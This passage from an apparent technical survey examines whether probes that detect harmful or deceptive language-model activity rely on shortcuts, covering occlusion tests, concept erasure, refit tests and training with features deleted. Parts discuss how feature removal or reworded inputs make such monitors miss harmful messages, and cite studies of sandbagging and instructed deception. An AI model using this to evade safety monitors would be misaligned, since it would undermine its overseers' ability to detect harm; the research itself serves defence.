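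Wang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases got 84% to 100% of the original test cases right, and usually over 95%. This is weaker evidence than the cleaned prompts, because it shows only that surface features were enough to separate the datasets. A probe could reach the same accuracy by using something else. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compared probes with similar baselines on a different task, recognising which capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes identified the targeted property in 79% of cases, while classifiers based on phrases or on sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a sentence's meaning) did so in about 62%. So whether a probe relies on wording depends on the task and the training data.

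When asked directly, the language models in Wang and colleagues' study labelled 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful prompts correctly. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tried to make more of this ability to recognise harm available to probes. They added an instruction after the user's message, telling the model to classify the request, and read the activation there. The instruction raised average AUROC on datasets absent from each probe's training by 3.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Gemma, but by only 0.6 for Qwen, where the probes were already close to the maximum.

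An instruction to sort messages into classes called "A" and "B" worked about as well on Llama and Gemma as one that named "malicious" and "benign". The gain therefore did not come from adding attack vocabulary to the prompt. This result also fits the feature-strength study, in which naming the intended feature had little effect on probes. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself. Because the added instruction is a fixed pattern of words, they could not rule out that the probes rely on such patterns.

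The result of an occlusion test can depend heavily on which tokens the probe averages over, as a small 2026 experiment shows. The experiment used activations from Llama-3.2-3B to train deception probes on 287 role-playing responses and test them on 912 honest or sandbagging responses to multiple-choice questions. Replacing each test response with one stock sentence that stated the same chosen answer raised AUROC from 0.22 to 0.43 for a probe that averaged over the whole response, but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.39 for a probe that averaged over the last four tokens.

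The experiment shows that the same replacement can move two probes' results in opposite directions. The first probe's apparent improvement was mostly the loss of a misleading signal, since 0.43 is still worse than guessing. The experiment does not measure sensitivity to deception, because the stock sentence removed the reasoning on which a response's label was based. It also tested only one sentence on one model, and knowing only which dataset a question came from was enough to reach 0.95.

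### Penalising the occlusion score

If occlusion can measure a detector's reliance on a word, training can also try to reduce it. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, did this for classifiers that flagged posts merely because they named a group, such as "Muslim" or "gay". They chose 25 such words and added a penalty to the training loss:

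classification loss + α × (sum of φ(w)² over the listed words in the post)

Here φ(w) is the occlusion score of word w and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because the score is squared, one large dependence is penalised more than several small ones. In the main version, φ(w) is an average over many variants of the post in which a language model has rewritten the neighbouring words. This estimates the word's own effect, so the classifier can still respond to combinations such as a group name with an insult.

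They trained BERT on about 24,000 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They tested it on other Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the listed words, and assumed that none of the articles was hate speech. The F1 score in the table, out of 100, combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags.

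| Training method | F1 on Gab | False alarms on news |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 22.2% |
| Listed words deleted | 63.4 | 10.2% |
| Plain occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 10.6% |
| Averaged occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% |
| Averaged occlusion penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 9.9% |

The stronger averaged penalty reduced false alarms as much as deleting the words did, and lost less accuracy on Gab. The weaker penalty's gain in F1 was smaller than the usual variation between training runs, so the drop in false alarms is the firm result.

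One could penalise the occlusion scores of all words instead of only those on a list. For the five-feature detectors, the squared scores add up to 29 with the uneven weights and 16.2 with the even ones, so this penalty would favour the even weights. But in a linear detector it is equivalent to the ordinary penalty on large weights, which did not fix gradient starvation. Kennedy and colleagues' method adds something beyond that penalty mainly because a person has decided which words should not matter.

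That dependence on a list is a weakness when the data changes. Bose, Aletras and colleagues (*Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection*, 2022) trained classifiers on one hate-speech dataset and tested them on another, in six combinations. Two versions of Kennedy and colleagues' method averaged 54.3 and 56.0 on a variant of F1, while ordinary BERT averaged 57.3. Bose and colleagues instead updated the list after every pass through the training data, using the classifier's mistakes on a small labelled sample from the new dataset. Combined with fixed lists of group names, this method scored about 59.

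The fixed list may not be the only reason for the poor result. Bose and colleagues also tried a fixed list of group names with other measures of a word's importance, based on attention or gradients, and averaged 57.6 to 58.8. These differences are all small compared with the variation between runs, which was often two to five points for a single pair of datasets.

More recent work has tried to direct classifiers toward the right words as well as away from the wrong ones. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trained a classifier's attention to match the words that human annotators marked as their reasons. The classifier's attention then matched people's much more closely in both English and Portuguese. However, it did worse than comparable BERT classifiers on one of the fairness measures, and collecting annotators' reasons costs more than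 collecting simple labels.

### When one span at a time is not enough

A penalty on individual words can reach zero while the classifier still depends on the whole list. Suppose a message consists of two suspicious words, each worth 5 points. The occlusion scores depend on how the classifier combines the words.

| The detector's score is | Full message | Hiding the first word | Hiding the second word | Hiding both |
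|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of the two | 10 | lowers it by 5 | lowers it by 5 | lowers it by 10 |
| The larger of the two | 5 | changes nothing | changes nothing | lowers it by 5 |
| The smaller of the two | 5 | lowers it by 5 | lowers it by 5 | lowers it by 5 |

Suppose a detector uses only two words. If either is enough for the full score, hiding one at a time changes nothing, so each has an occlusion score of zero. A probe that takes the highest-scoring token, one of the alternatives to averaging that Kramár and colleagues tried, behaves this way. If the detector needs both words, hiding either one removes the entire score, so each seems to account for all of it. Only hiding both words together distinguishes these cases. Rewriting the neighbouring words, as Kennedy and colleagues do, helps when the second word is close by, but not when it is in another paragraph.

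Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a larger scale. When they removed the harmful content, the probes still flagged most prompts, and the probes stopped flagging them only when they removed the phrasing too. The experiment does not show that the probes used none of the content, though someone who had tested the content alone might have concluded that.

Joint occlusions are hard to test exhaustively because there are so many of them. A text of n words has 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets of words to hide, which is 1,023 sets for 10 words and more than a million for 20. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Hase and colleagues could check every set only for texts of about 10 tokens or fewer. For longer texts, they allowed each search method about 1,000 runs of the model per text.

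Within that budget, only one method consistently beat trying random sets. It started from ten random sets and kept making small changes to each, accepting a change only if it improved the result. On a dataset of yes/no questions, hiding the words that this search chose lowered the classifier's confidence by 73 points on average, compared with 56 for random search. Even when a good search finds no damaging combination, one may still exist.

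Grouping words reduces the number of combinations to hide. Five groups, such as topic words, phrasing, formatting, language and stated intentions, have only 31 combinations. The result then depends on whether the developer chose the right groups.

### Retraining after removal

A low score on altered text can mean that the detector needed what is missing, or that the altered text confused it. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this second effect can be. Their image classifier was right on 76.7% of ordinary photographs, but on only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value. A new classifier, trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed, and most of the first classifier's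 drop came from its unfamiliarity with altered images. Hooker and colleagues called this procedure ROAR ("remove and retrain") and used it to judge methods that rank pixels by importance.

Retraining changes what the test measures. A frozen test removes a feature and scores the existing detector without retraining it, so it measures what that detector relies on. A refit test, such as ROAR, trains a new detector on the remaining features, so it measures whether they are enough for the task. Without the first feature of the five-feature messages, the uneven detector misses the harmful message. A new detector trained on the other four features would catch it, so the refit result shows that a better detector is possible but gives no reason to trust the old one.

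The two tests can disagree even about a feature that contains no information about the label. Hooker and colleagues built a dataset with 16 features that all shared a source of noise, but only four were related to the label. An existing linear model quickly lost accuracy as unrelated features were removed, while retrained models lost no accuracy until related features were removed too. The unrelated features had helped the first model cancel the shared noise. Hooker and colleagues treat the early drop in accuracy as an error of the frozen test, which it is if the aim is to find informative features. But the model did depend on the unrelated features, and anyone able to alter them could have changed its decisions.

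When a detector faces an opponent, its failure on an altered text matters if that text could occur in use, however strange it looks. A message full of mask tokens will probably never arrive, so missing one matters little, but a fluent message that avoids the expected words may well arrive. Replacing text with plausible alternatives is therefore the most relevant way to hide it in a frozen test, provided that someone checks that the altered message is still harmful.

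Refit tests are also biased in another way. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the importance rankings that ROAR evaluates. Blurring can't add information about the classifier, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The shape of the hidden area seems to be the cause. On photographs of birds, retrained accuracy was 71% when half the pixels were hidden at random but 28% when one random block of the same size was hidden, because the pixels around a scattered hidden pixel show nearly the same thing. Text probably behaves similarly, since deleting a paragraph also removes the synonyms and repetitions within it, while scattered deletions leave many of them in place. A fair test should therefore compare the chosen spans with random spans of the same length.

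## What does erasing a concept from the activations show?

Concept erasure changes only the activations, whereas occlusion changes the text that a detector scores. A developer picks a concept, finds the directions that represent it, and removes them from every activation before the detector computes its score.

Erasing a concept that a harm probe isn't meant to detect, such as a message's language, can test whether the probe depends on that concept. Researchers can also erase harmfulness itself to test whether the activations hold that information in more than one place.

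### How to erase a concept

The simplest erasure projects out a single probe's direction, but a newly trained probe can often still recover the concept. The solution that Ravfogel and colleagues proposed, iterative nullspace projection, repeats the step:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project the classifier's direction out of every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and project out its direction too.
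4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so for a yes/no concept each round removes one dimension. In a test on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds.

The method can remove a lot besides the concept. *LEACE* (2023) describes a test in which 20 rounds on BERT's activations, aimed at parts of speech, removed 360 dimensions and still left a classifier better than guessing. The paper's own method, also called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), removed 17. It needs no repetition, only one formula:

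r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes/no concept, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − [v·(x − μ) / (v·δ)] δ

where δ is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, and v is δ multiplied by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. The two averages differ by δ before the change. Afterwards they differ by

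δ − [v·δ / (v·δ)] δ = 0

Once erasure makes the average activation the same for both classes, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant score. A linear probe's average score on a class equals its score at the class's average activation, so every linear probe has the same average score on both classes. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, replacing every score with that average never raises the average loss. *LEACE* also proves the converse, that the averages must be equal if no linear probe beats a constant score. Of all linear maps that make the averages equal, its formula changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance.

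The guarantee covers only the activations that went into the formula. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a logistic probe trained on those same activations must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so that result is no evidence that the erasure worked. Checking the erasure requires new data, on which errors in the estimated averages leave some of the concept behind. The amount left grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples, which is a problem with 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred examples.

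### Crossing the frozen test with the refit test

After erasing a concept, a developer can run both tests on the same activations by scoring the existing detector unchanged and then training a new one of the same kind. Together, the tests have four possible outcomes.

| | A new detector succeeds | A new detector fails |
|---|---|---|
| The old detector still works | The old detector does not need the erased directions | Something went wrong in the retraining |
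| The old detector fails | The information is redundant, but the old detector does not use the redundancy | This class of detector has no other source |

If an old detector still works after the erasure but a newly trained one fails, the cause is probably too few examples or a new shortcut in the altered training data. Training could have found the old detector, so its success proves that a good detector exists.

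*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a two-coordinate example to show how the tests can give different results. Suppose the activation is h = (y, y), where y is 1 for harmful text and −1 for harmless text, so both coordinates carry the same information. A probe flags any text that scores above zero.

| Probe's weights | Direction removed | Old probe's score | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | First coordinate | Always 0, so it fails | Succeeds, using the second coordinate |
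| 0, 1 | First coordinate | Still y, so it works | Succeeds |
| 1, 1 | First coordinate | Falls from 2y to y, so it works | Succeeds |
| 1, 1 | The probe's own direction | Always 0, so it fails | Fails, because nothing remains |

If the activation were instead (y, noise), removing the first coordinate would defeat both the old probe and any new one.

The first and last rows of the table both show the effect of removing the probe's own direction. If the probe ignored the second copy, this leaves that copy for a new probe to find, but if the probe used both copies equally, it removes both. A developer who removes a probe's own direction and finds that retraining fails might therefore conclude that the probe relied on a single source, when it had spread its weight evenly over everything available. To learn whether a detector relies on one source, the developer has to remove that source and leave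 the rest, as in the third row.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

The frozen part of the test can also be a language model. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used nullspace projection to erase grammatical properties from BERT's last layer, then measured how well BERT could still predict words, compared with about 94% accuracy beforehand. Deleting many directions causes damage regardless of what they represent, so the study also removed equal numbers of random directions for comparison.

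| Erased property | Probe's accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could identify where phrases start far more accurately than the 59% expected from guessing, yet erasing this property did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure. Comparing against random removals also matters, because removing any 585 directions would have caused nearly half of the accuracy loss seen when erasing fine-grained parts of speech.

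In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased property back to the model as an explicit extra input and retrained the final layer. Word prediction mostly recovered, which suggests that the missing property had caused most of the loss. It did not fully recover for grammatical dependency labels, where the erasure had removed 738 directions and presumably much other information with them.

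Jiang criticizes a shorter version of this test that is common in interpretability research. The researcher removes only the probe's one direction, runs the model, and treats a large drop in performance as proof that the model needs the information and a small drop as proof that it does not. Jiang trained five kinds of small network on three formal tasks: tracking whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones, combining rearrangements of three objects, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Each combination was run four times, for 60 runs in total. In 58 of them, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy after the one direction was removed. The information was still there, so neither a large drop nor a small one could show whether the model needed it.

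Jiang then repeated the projection, removing up to 100 directions, and measured how much of the model's above-chance accuracy was lost. On the first two tasks, removing one direction had lowered this accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole subspace lowered it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by at most 3.9%.

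Erasing the concept from the activations of two small pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, reduced their relative accuracy on the odd-or-even task by 0.71 and 0.89, while erasing random subspaces reduced it by less than 0.03. These figures are averages over four runs that varied widely. The erasure was also incomplete. A new probe did no better than guessing in only 4 of 16 runs across the pretrained models, so complete erasure might have reduced accuracy further. The comparison is weaker on the bracket task, because erasing a random subspace of the same size reduced Pythia's relative accuracy by 0.42.

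None of these were safety tasks. A network that tracks brackets has an exact quantity to represent, and a language model may represent deception quite differently. The reasoning behind the refit check also applies to safety probes, but the numbers may differ.

The one-direction test is also more useful for a detector than for Jiang's purpose. It cannot show that a network needs some information, but it does show whether the network breaks when a particular direction is removed, which is what matters if the concern is that a detector relies on one feature.

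### Repeated erasure on harm and deception probes

In the closest safety study of this kind, *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each of 55 categories of harm, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate. They then removed each probe's direction from the activations, which necessarily made that probe fail, and trained a second probe for the same category. The second probes were also highly accurate, averaging 90%, so the activations held more information than the first probes used.

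It is less clear what the second probes had found. Each category had only 10 harmful prompts, compared with 10 harmless ones from Alpaca, whose ordinary instructions differ from harmful test prompts in phrasing as well as content. That difference misled the probes that Wang and colleagues tested, and several details suggest that it played a part here. The 55 directions were nearly the same, with a single component accounting for at least 95% of their variation in all but one layer. The second set of directions also lay mostly along one line. "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman" were among the ten highest-scoring words for both the weapons probe at one layer and the data-theft probe at another. Average accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts from other datasets was 65%. Refitting can therefore find a second copy of a shortcut as easily as a second sign of harm.

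Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) applied the full repeated projection to deception in *Caught in the Act*. They had models argue for correct and incorrect answers to factual questions and trained probes to tell the arguments apart. Reducing the probes to guessing took about 20 rounds in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter one. They did this partly to check that the probes were detecting deception and not something correlated with it. Finding many directions cannot show that, because the models were deceptive on instruction. Their prompts told them to defend a wrong answer, and traces of that instruction could also occupy many directions.

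The number of rounds also doesn't measure how many independent sources of information there are, because it depends on the probes. Suppose an activation contains ten copies of y. Erasing y takes ten rounds if each probe uses one coordinate, but only one round if the first probe weights all ten equally.

Real activations behave similarly. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between class averages hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared removing one direction with nullspace projection, using probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, removing the direction chosen to damage linear classifiers most reduced AUROC from 0.94 to 0.48, while 32 rounds of nullspace projection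 reduced it only to 0.73. The other four models showed the same pattern. Needing a hundred rounds may therefore reflect how inefficiently the probes' directions cover the signal more than how many backups a detector could use.

Even directions that encode the same information may offer little protection. A language model can encode one fact about the text, such as the presence of a chemical's name, in many directions. Removing one direction from the activations leaves the rest, but replacing the name in the prompt removes the fact from all of them. Redundancy protects against the loss of a single direction, but someone who can only write prompts can't remove one of these directions without removing the others.

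### Erasing more than the concept

Every method so far identifies a concept by its statistical relation to the activations, and features correlated with the concept share that relation. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe can put some weight on a correlated feature even when the concept has its own coordinates in the activation and these alone classify it perfectly. This happens when the probe is trained for the largest margin and the correlated feature helps with the few examples closest to the boundary.

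Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for harm (1 if harmful, −1 if harmless) and one for language (1 for French, −1 for English). A harm detector ignores language and flags any text whose harm coordinate is above 0.5. Most harmful texts in the training data are French, so a probe for language gets weights of 0.6 on harm and 0.8 on language. Projecting out the probe's direction changes the harm coordinate as follows.

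| Text | Harm coordinate before | Harm coordinate after "erasing language" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, French | 1 | 0.16 |
| Harmful, English | 1 | 1.12 |
| Harmless, French | −1 | −1.12 |
| Harmless, English | −1 | −0.16 |

The detector now misses harmful French texts. A frozen test would suggest that it had depended on language, but the erasure introduced that dependence.

Kumar and colleagues found this effect in trained classifiers. They built "clean" classifiers that did not use a given concept, then erased the concept with nullspace projection, which should have changed nothing. In one test, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Whenever the concept and the label were correlated in the data used for the erasure, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. Stopping earlier did not solve the problem.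 In a synthetic task where the concept and label agreed on 80% of examples, when a classifier's accuracy began to drop, it was more sensitive to the concept than before the erasure started. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that all these classifiers used the concept.

The random-direction control does not reveal this error, because a random direction is unlikely to overlap with the label's features. In this example, restoring the concept as an extra input does not reveal it either. A retrained detector could add 0.48 times the language value to the harm coordinate, which gives 0.64 for both harmful texts and −0.64 for both harmless ones. This full recovery would seem to confirm that the original detector needed language. A better check is to run the same erasure on a detector known to be clean, which Kumar and colleagues recommend as a basic test of any erasure method.

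Better estimation would not remove the conflict entirely. He et al. prove that when a concept and a label are associated, no erasure can equalise the concept's averages both over the whole dataset and within each label while keeping any linear signal about the label. Suppose 90% of French texts and 10% of English texts are harmful. A score of 1 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones then averages 0.9 in French and 0.1 in English. Overall erasure makes these averages equal. If harmful texts still score 1 point higher than harmless ones within each language, every French text must score 0.8 below an English text with the same label. A harmful French text would then score only 0.2 above a harmless English one.

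Their alternative equalises the averages within each label, which removes at most two directions for a yes/no concept and a yes/no label. The remaining link between language and harm comes from the labels themselves. Ravfogel and colleagues had similarly suggested training each round's classifier only on examples with one label. He and colleagues tested the within-label method on chest X-rays, with a chest tube as the concept and a collapsed lung as the label. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under ordinary LEACE.

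For a harm or deception probe, erasing the concept within each label is the more sensible default. But this requires examples of all four combinations of label and concept, which safety datasets may not have. If every deceptive example came from one pipeline and every honest example from another, no erasure can separate the pipeline from deception.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

A concept can also survive erasure in a form that linear probes cannot use. Suppose the activation along one direction is 0 when the concept is absent, and 1 or −1 equally often when it is present. The average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE would change nothing, but a detector that squares the value can identify the concept perfectly. In Ravfogel and colleagues' word vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after the projection had reduced linear classifiers to guessing.

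These traces matter most for nonlinear detectors and for erasure at an early layer, because the model's later layers are nonlinear and may make a trace readable to a linear probe again. *LEACE* addresses the early-layer problem by erasing at every layer in turn, computing each layer's formula from activations that the earlier erasures have changed. For nonlinear detectors, successfully refitting a linear probe shows redundancy, but a failed refit rules out another source only for linear probes.

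Recent methods try to remove the nonlinear traces as well. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) uses a measure of nonlinear statistical dependence and tracks how much useful information disappears as the erasure gets stronger. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, report a better trade-off between erasing the concept and keeping useful information, with a simpler design. An encoder network compresses each activation x into a vector z, and a decoder network reconstructs x from z and the concept's value. Since the decoder is given the concept, z does not need to contain it. To remove it from z, training penalizes any dependence between z and the concept.

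Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is statistically independent of the concept, no classifier can recover the concept from z, and z keeps as much of the other information as possible. When they erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, the activations remained more useful for predicting professions than after Obliviator's erasure, even when only Obliviator had access to the profession labels.

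This only partly answers the objection about nonlinear traces. Training may not reach perfect reconstruction or independence, so in practice the evidence is still that the particular nonlinear probes tested did poorly. *LEACE* conjectures that a general solution is infeasible, because activations could hold a concept in encrypted form. The proof also assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of the concept. That assumption fails when language and harm are correlated, so the method still faces the conflict that He and colleagues describe. In simulations, Simai and colleagues found that small departures from independence did only a little damage.

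An old probe cannot score z, because it was trained on the original activations. But the decoder can rebuild every activation with the same value of the concept, for instance as though every message were in English, and the old probe can score the result. This would extend the frozen test to nonlinear traces. Errors in the reconstruction could also change the score, so the test would need a control that rebuilds each message with its true language.

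### Why a diagnosis does not harden the detector

Neither test changes the old probe's weights. If the old probe fails without some feature and a new probe succeeds, switching to the new probe changes which feature the decision depends on, but the new probe may also depend on a single feature. In the two-coordinate case, the new probe has weights of 0 and 1, so erasing the second coordinate makes it fail.

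Retraining on erased activations can even undo part of the erasure's effect. In the test of LEACE on biographies, erasing gender reduced a profession classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also reduced the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession, from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased activations raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. The erasure had equalised the average activations for women and men overall, but not within each profession, so the new classifier could probably use the remaining differences. Removing a spurious feature before training is a possible remedy, but the developer must first know which feature is spurious.

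Using nullspace projection in a deception detector has not helped either. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested several kinds of probe on four types of lie that differed from the training data. A probe based on the projection averaged an AUROC of 0.47, the same as plain logistic regression and slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained and tested on the same type of lie, using the model's activations after a follow-up question about its honesty, averaged 0.93. The activations could therefore support a much better detector, but training it required labelled examples of the same type of lie.

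## Does training with features missing make a detector harder to evade?

The most direct way to make a detector cope without a feature it relies on is to delete features from the training examples while keeping the labels. The detector then has to label the examples correctly from the features that remain. Most research on this method concerns spam and malware filters. The two main versions are worst-case deletion, which removes the features that help the detector most, and dropout, which removes features at random.

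### Deleting the features that matter most

Globerson and Roweis treat training as a game between a developer and an opponent. The developer chooses the weights, and the opponent, who knows them, sets K features in each training example to zero. The developer looks for the weights that perform best when the opponent removes the features whose loss does the most damage.

The mathematics starts from the margin used earlier, m = y(w·x + b), where y is 1 for a harmful example and −1 for a harmless one. The loss on an example is max(0, 1 − m), known as the hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches 1 and rises steadily below that. Feature j contributes ywⱼxⱼ to the margin, so setting it to zero subtracts exactly that amount. The opponent does the most damage by deleting the K largest contributions. If S is their sum, the worst-case loss is

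max(0, 1 − m + S)

In the five-feature example, b is −4.5, the negative of the threshold, and the opponent cannot delete it. Both detectors therefore give the complete harmful message a margin of 9 − 4.5 = 4.5.

| Features deleted (K) | Margin with weights 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Loss | Margin with weights 1.8 each | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
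| 3 | −2.5 | 3.5 | −0.9 | 1.9 |

The two detectors have the same loss on this message when no features are deleted, but the evenly weighted one has a lower loss when one or more are deleted.

S is awkward to minimise directly, because the features that belong to it change as the weights change. Globerson and Roweis replaced it with the smallest possible value of

Kz + v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + …

where no vⱼ is negative and z + vⱼ is at least as large as feature j's contribution. The smallest value comes from setting z to the Kth largest contribution and each vⱼ to the amount by which feature j exceeds it. For the uneven detector and K = 2, z is 1 and v₁ is 4, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6, which matches 5 + 1. Training then becomes a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that existing software can solve. But it needs a separate v for every feature of every example, and they considered it practical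 for about a thousand features and a thousand examples.

This opponent can delete different features from each example. Globerson and Roweis also considered a weaker opponent, who must delete the same features from every example, as happens when a camera pixel is dead. Training against the weaker opponent is a harder problem, though, and they could solve it easily only when there were few possible sets of deletions to check.

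Their first test used artificial data with 20 features, one of which affected the label much more than the others. They trained on complete examples with K = 1, then deleted the strong feature from a growing share of the test examples. They compared the worst-case method with a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on squared weights. The SVM's error rose with the share of deletions, while the worst-case method's error stayed roughly constant.

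They then tested both methods on real data with small training sets. They trained on 50 images of each of two similar handwritten digits and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from each test image. The worst-case method lost less accuracy than the SVM. For spam, they trained on 50 emails and deleted up to 50 word features. On a public collection with 57 features, the worst-case method made fewer errors even when nothing was missing. On a collection of 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, with 185 features, its advantage lasted up to about 20 deletions, after which both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class.

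In the digit and spam tests, however, Globerson and Roweis deleted features at random and chose K using held-out examples with the same number of features deleted. The results show that the method helps when a roughly known number of features goes missing by accident, which is an easier test than an opponent who chooses which features to delete.

Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, ran that test. They also changed the training by capping the size of every weight instead of penalising squared weights. In a simple experiment, they generated 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary features, flipped each label with a probability of 20%, and added two features that were exact copies of the resulting label. With one copy removed from the test data, neither an SVM nor their method made any errors. With both removed, the SVM was wrong 47.7% of the time,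 close to guessing, while their method was wrong 22% of the time, close to the 20% that the flipped labels made unavoidable.

The SVM had put essentially all its weight on the two perfect features. Their method did better partly because they had specified which features were valuable. They gave each ordinary feature an importance value of 1 and each perfect feature a value of 10, then trained the classifier to handle losing features worth 20 in total, which is just enough to cover both perfect ones. A developer who doesn't know which features are suspiciously good would have to estimate these values.

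Dekel and Shamir tested detectors on spam and on telling the digit 4 from 7. They estimated each feature's value from how much information it gave about the label, and a simulated opponent then removed the most valuable features from each example. The SVM's error rose much faster than that of the capped detectors. Their main method also clearly beat Globerson and Roweis's when the deletions were random.

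### Deleting features at random

Dropout removes features at random, without an adversary to choose them. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues, 2014) showed that for some losses a developer doesn't have to generate the corrupted examples, because a formula gives the average loss over all of them.

Suppose training sets each feature to zero with probability d, and otherwise divides it by 1 − d so that its average stays at xⱼ. The average of its square is then

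(1 − d) × xⱼ²/(1 − d)² = xⱼ²/(1 − d)

and subtracting xⱼ² gives its variance, xⱼ² × d/(1 − d). With the squared loss, (w·x − y)², the average loss is the loss at the average score plus the variance of the score:

(w·x − y)² + d/(1 − d) × [(w₁x₁)² + (w₂x₂)² + …]

Dropout therefore has the same effect as a penalty on the features' squared contributions. When d = 0.5, the factor d/(1 − d) is 1, so the penalty for the complete harmful message equals the sum of its squared occlusion scores, which is 29 for the uneven weights and 16.2 for the even ones. When d = 0.9, the factor is 9, and the penalties are 261 and 145.8.

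This penalty differs from an ordinary penalty on squared weights when features have different sizes. In the gradient starvation example, the two features had sizes 3 and 1, and training stopped at a margin of 5. The table shows the weights that reach this margin with the smallest penalty.

| Penalty | Weights | Contributions to the margin | Margin if the large feature is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
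| Squared weights | 1.5 and 0.5 | 4.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dropout, squared loss | 0.83 and 2.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 |

The ordinary penalty leaves the larger feature with 90% of the margin, as gradient starvation did, while dropout removes the advantage of size. Similarly, Van der Maaten and colleagues write that dropout encourages a non-zero weight on each feature, in case that feature is one of those not dropped. The calculation applies only to a linear detector that receives both features as separate inputs. But dropout did not fix gradient starvation in the network that had to learn a curved boundary.

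For cross-entropy, the average has no simple formula, but it is easy to calculate directly for one or two features. If one feature supplies the whole margin of 5, dropout at d = 0.5 reduces the margin to 0 half the time and doubles it to 10 the other half, so the average loss is 0.35. If two features supply 2.5 each, both are dropped only a quarter of the time, and the average loss is 0.18. Without dropout, the loss is 0.007 in both cases.

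Van der Maaten and colleagues used dropout to train classifiers to tell positive Amazon product reviews from negative ones, with 20,000 word features and about 2,000 training reviews. Dropout cut the error rate by up to a relative 22% on test reviews with nothing missing. The best dropout rates were 0.8 to 0.9, and the error rose sharply above 0.9. The researchers suggest that high rates helped because few of the words in a review express an opinion.

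Van der Maaten and colleagues also compared dropout with Globerson and Roweis's worst-case method on handwritten digits, deleting random pixels from the test images. Dropout with a logistic loss (cross-entropy with two labels) did better at every level of deletion. With half the pixels missing, it cut the error of an ordinary logistic classifier by 60%, while the worst-case method improved only modestly on an ordinary SVM. They concluded that preparing for the average case is better than preparing for the worst.

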